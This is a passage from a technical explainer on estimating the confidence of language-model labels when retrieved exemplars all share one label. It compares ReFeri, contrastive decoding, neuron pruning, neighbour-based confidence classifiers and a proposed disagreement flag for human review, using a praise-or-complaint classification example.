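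Agreement among twenty free answers did better than either form of verification. It had an AUROC of 0.802 and averaged 51 per cent, close to the actual accuracy. Del and colleagues found stated confidence more informative than agreement on average, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used reasoning models and at most eight samples, and their best score still included agreement. Both results are reasons to keep the free answers after verification.

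Free-form answers can also disagree because a question has more than one right answer. When asked for a painkiller sold without prescription, a model may answer paracetamol in some samples and ibuprofen in others. On questions with six right answers, Llama was right 62 per cent of the time, but its agreement score averaged 36 per cent. Similarly, both labels may fit a comment from a customer who likes an update but complains about its timing.

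Wang and colleagues deal with this by adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. That doesn't suit the company's task, because with only two allowed labels the probabilities always add up to 1. Allowing a third label, "both", would be a better solution.

### Penalising answers that mimic the exemplars

The method that Lee and colleagues call ReFeri reuses the exemplars to choose among several answers. It rewards an answer that fits the exemplars but penalises one that fits them too closely. For each candidate, it works as follows:

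1. Calculate the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the exemplars and the new question. This is the forward score.
2. Find the exemplar most similar to the new question, and replace it in the prompt with the new question and the candidate answer.
3. Calculate the log-probability of the removed exemplar's own answer in this altered prompt, and subtract its log-probability with no exemplars. The result is the backward penalty.
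4. Subtract the penalty from the forward score.

Let q be the new question, r the candidate answer and X the exemplars. If the nearest exemplar has the question q* and the answer a*, and X′ is the altered set, then

score(r) = log P(r | q, X) − [log P(a* | q*, X′) − log P(a* | q*)]

The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If y is the new question with its candidate answer, then

log P(y) = log P(y | X) − [log P(X | y) − log P(X)]

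With exact probabilities, the subtraction would cancel the exemplars' entire contribution and leave the model's probability without them, which is 0.40 for praise in the running example. ReFeri cancels only part of the contribution because it approximates the bracketed term with a single exemplar and keeps the others in the prompt.

ReFeri was tested on seven benchmarks, most of which test reasoning, by having it choose among five answers from each of three models. Its choices were on average 8.2 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than random choices. Much of this gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 43.4 to 51.3 per cent, while GPT-4o's rose from 68.4 to 71.5 per cent.

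Random selection is an easy baseline to beat when the system could take a majority vote instead. In a separate comparison, ReFeri beat majority voting by 1.8 points with Llama and 0.4 with GPT-4o, but lost by 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini. Weighting the votes by ReFeri's scores beat plain majority voting with all three models.

The penalty contributed little in ablation tests with Llama, changing accuracy by +0.1, +1.2 and −0.4 points on three benchmarks compared with the forward score alone. It was more useful against deliberate mimicry. Pasting the text of an exemplar's answer into a wrong candidate reduced accuracy with the forward score alone from 45.3 to 33.3 per cent, but ReFeri still scored 47.5 per cent.

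Copying one label is different from copying a passage, and the penalty would probably miss it. In the earlier invented results, the odds of praise were 4:1 when the model generated a label after seeing five praise exemplars. Suppose ReFeri replaces the nearest exemplar, a sincere "Great, it works again since the update", with the customer's message. If the candidate label is "praise", all five labels in the prompt are still praise, and the model might give the removed exemplar's label a probability of 0.98. If the candidate is "complaint", four praise labels remain, and the probability might be 0.90.

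The removed label's probability without exemplars is the same for both candidates, so it cancels. The final odds for praise are 4 × 0.90 / 0.98, or about 3.7 to 1. The choice would reverse only if a single complaint in the prompt lowered the probability of "praise" for a clearly pleased customer from 0.98 to below 0.25.

The penalty is small here because the other four exemplars already make "praise" easy to predict. Removing them would increase the penalty, but it would then also count against "praise" when "praise" is right. Lee and colleagues found that the penalty raised accuracy only from 44.9 to 47.1 per cent on pairs in which the wrong answer resembled the nearest exemplar's answer more than the right answer did. They didn't test exemplars that all share one label.

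### Subtracting the output from wrong pairs

In-context contrastive decoding also compares two prompts, but it works on the logits before the model chooses an answer. In the version by Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, the first prompt contains the real exemplars. The second keeps their labels in place but swaps each input for one that belongs under a different label. If z and z⁻ are the logits from the two prompts, the adjusted logits are

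z + α(z − z⁻)

with α usually set to 1. For the company, the second prompt would contain five complaints, each wrongly labelled "praise".

Both prompts therefore contain the same five labels. If the model only copies the label, z and z⁻ are equal, the bracket is zero, and the odds stay at 4:1. The subtraction doesn't remove the shared pull towards praise, because z still includes it. Contextual calibration divides out that pull, but it left part of the error in Liu's tests.

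If the model uses the relation between texts and labels, the result depends on which wrong pairs the second prompt contains. With α at 1, the adjusted odds are the square of the original odds divided by the odds from the second prompt. If the original odds of praise are 4:1 and the second prompt gives 2:1, the result is 16 / 2, or 8:1, and the model becomes more confident in praise. If the swapped texts include sarcastic complaints like the new message, copying their wrong labels might raise the second prompt's odds to 8:1, and the result would fall to 2:1.

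The method is meant to give exemplars more weight relative to what the model learned in training, which is the opposite of what the company needs. It also improves accuracy little when similarity search has already chosen the exemplars. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average accuracy over seven tasks from 77.6 to 79.4 per cent with random exemplars, but only from 80.2 to 80.9 per cent with nearest neighbours. With Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy with nearest neighbours didn't change.

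### Removing neurons that copy

Another approach is to alter the model. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) looked for neurons that make a model repeat an exemplar's answer when that answer is wrong. The researchers gave models exemplars that paired words with their number of vowels, then selected prompts where no exemplar contained the right number but the model repeated a number from one of them. This resembles the company's problem, in which "complaint" is missing from the retrieved labels.

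To find the neurons responsible, they used integrated gradients, which raises a neuron from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the gap between the probability of the exemplars' answers and that of the right answer. They then set the highest-scoring neurons in one part of the network to zero, and chose how many to include based on accuracy on further vowel-counting prompts.

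Removing these neurons also helped on other tasks. When the prompt gave one example of capitalising a lower-case letter, OPT-350M's accuracy rose from 24 to 51 per cent and GPT-2 Small's from 24 to 53. Removing the same number of random neurons gave 23 and 34 per cent. With four examples, the unpruned models already scored 92 and 100 per cent, so they had little room to improve. The method also improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on film reviews.

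These results show that copying can be reduced without new exemplars, at least in small, older models. They don't show that the same change would help a verifier, which answers "True" rather than repeating a label such as "praise". The neurons were also chosen using cases where copying was always wrong, whereas the label shared by similar messages is often right. A bank would have to treat the model with changed weights as a new model, and a company that uses a model through an outside provider usually couldn't change the weights.

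*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that switched off attention heads instead of neurons. Corrupted exemplars raised the average entropy of Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 0.095 to 0.116, and switching off the heads most susceptible to them lowered it to 0.112. The reduction is small, and it makes the model more certain, which is the opposite of what a model that has collapsed onto one answer needs.

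### Estimating confidence outside the prompt

Similar past cases can inform a confidence score without appearing in the prompt. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a language model's answer is right. For each new question, they found the 20 most similar past questions and recorded how similar each one was and whether the model had answered it correctly. The classifiers combined this information with uncertainty scores for the new answer.

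The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1. The middle column uses one answer per question, and the last column adds scores based on how much 20 further answers varied.

| Questions | Model's own confidence | With similar past questions | With further answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Web searches (Natural Questions) | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
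| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

Past questions alone added between 0 and 0.035, so most of the improvement came from the variation among free answers. Calibration improved much more. On web searches, the full classifier reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.322 to 0.029. Rescaling the model's own confidence with a single fitted number reduced it further, to 0.016, but on short facts this left a gap of 0.183, while the classifier left 0.040.

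This method uses the neighbours' records of past success rather than their class labels, but the neighbours can still be one-sided. If the 20 nearest messages were all sincere and the model got them right, their record would suggest that it will also be right about the sarcastic one. The company could add two features, the split among the free answers and the mix of labels among the exemplars. If it has enough checked examples of divided answers with unanimous exemplars, a classifier might then learn that this combination often leads to mistakes.

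### A disagreement flag

A company without those examples could start with a fixed rule. No study seems to have tested this one, which is an inference from the methods above:

1. Keep the full set of free answers after verification.
2. Calculate the entropy of the exemplars' labels. Five praise labels give 0 bits, and four praise labels with one complaint give 0.72.
3. If the free answers were divided and the exemplars' entropy is 0, don't accept the verifier's probability.
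4. Send the message to a person, or first try again with contrastive retrieval.

The rule for when to abstain should be applied outside the model, because showing a model examples may not teach it to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that examples and written reasoning each had a negligible effect on how often language models declined to answer medical questions.

Ten free answers can reasonably be called "divided" if at least two differ from the majority. This rule flags about 95 per cent of messages for which the model's true split is 60/40. It also flags about 9 per cent of those with a 95/5 split, but drawing more samples would reduce these false alarms. The second condition also matters. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that a model's most probable free answer matched its highest-rated answer at verification for only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions, so flagging every mismatch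 would have sent 41 per cent of the questions to a person.

Many flagged answers will be right. In the earlier hidden-label example, five praise labels raised the probability of praise from 40 to 73 per cent, so a reviewer would confirm praise for about three in four such messages. The review pays for itself if a wrong label costs more than about 3.7 times as much as a review (1 / 0.27). If the company has reliably measured the 73 per cent, it can use that figure in place of the verifier's 0.96, so the flag is most useful when no such measurement exists.

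The flag will also miss some errors. If a message uses "great" sarcastically and the model reads it as praise in all ten free answers, the answers aren't divided and the flag stays off. A single complaint among the exemplars also switches the flag off, even if it is unrelated to the message. If the store contains no complaints, the second condition is always true, so the flag depends only on the free answers.

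The company could test whether the exemplar condition is worth having by comparing the flag with a simpler rule that sends a person the messages whose free answers disagree most. Both rules should send the same number of messages, and the better rule is the one that catches more wrong labels.
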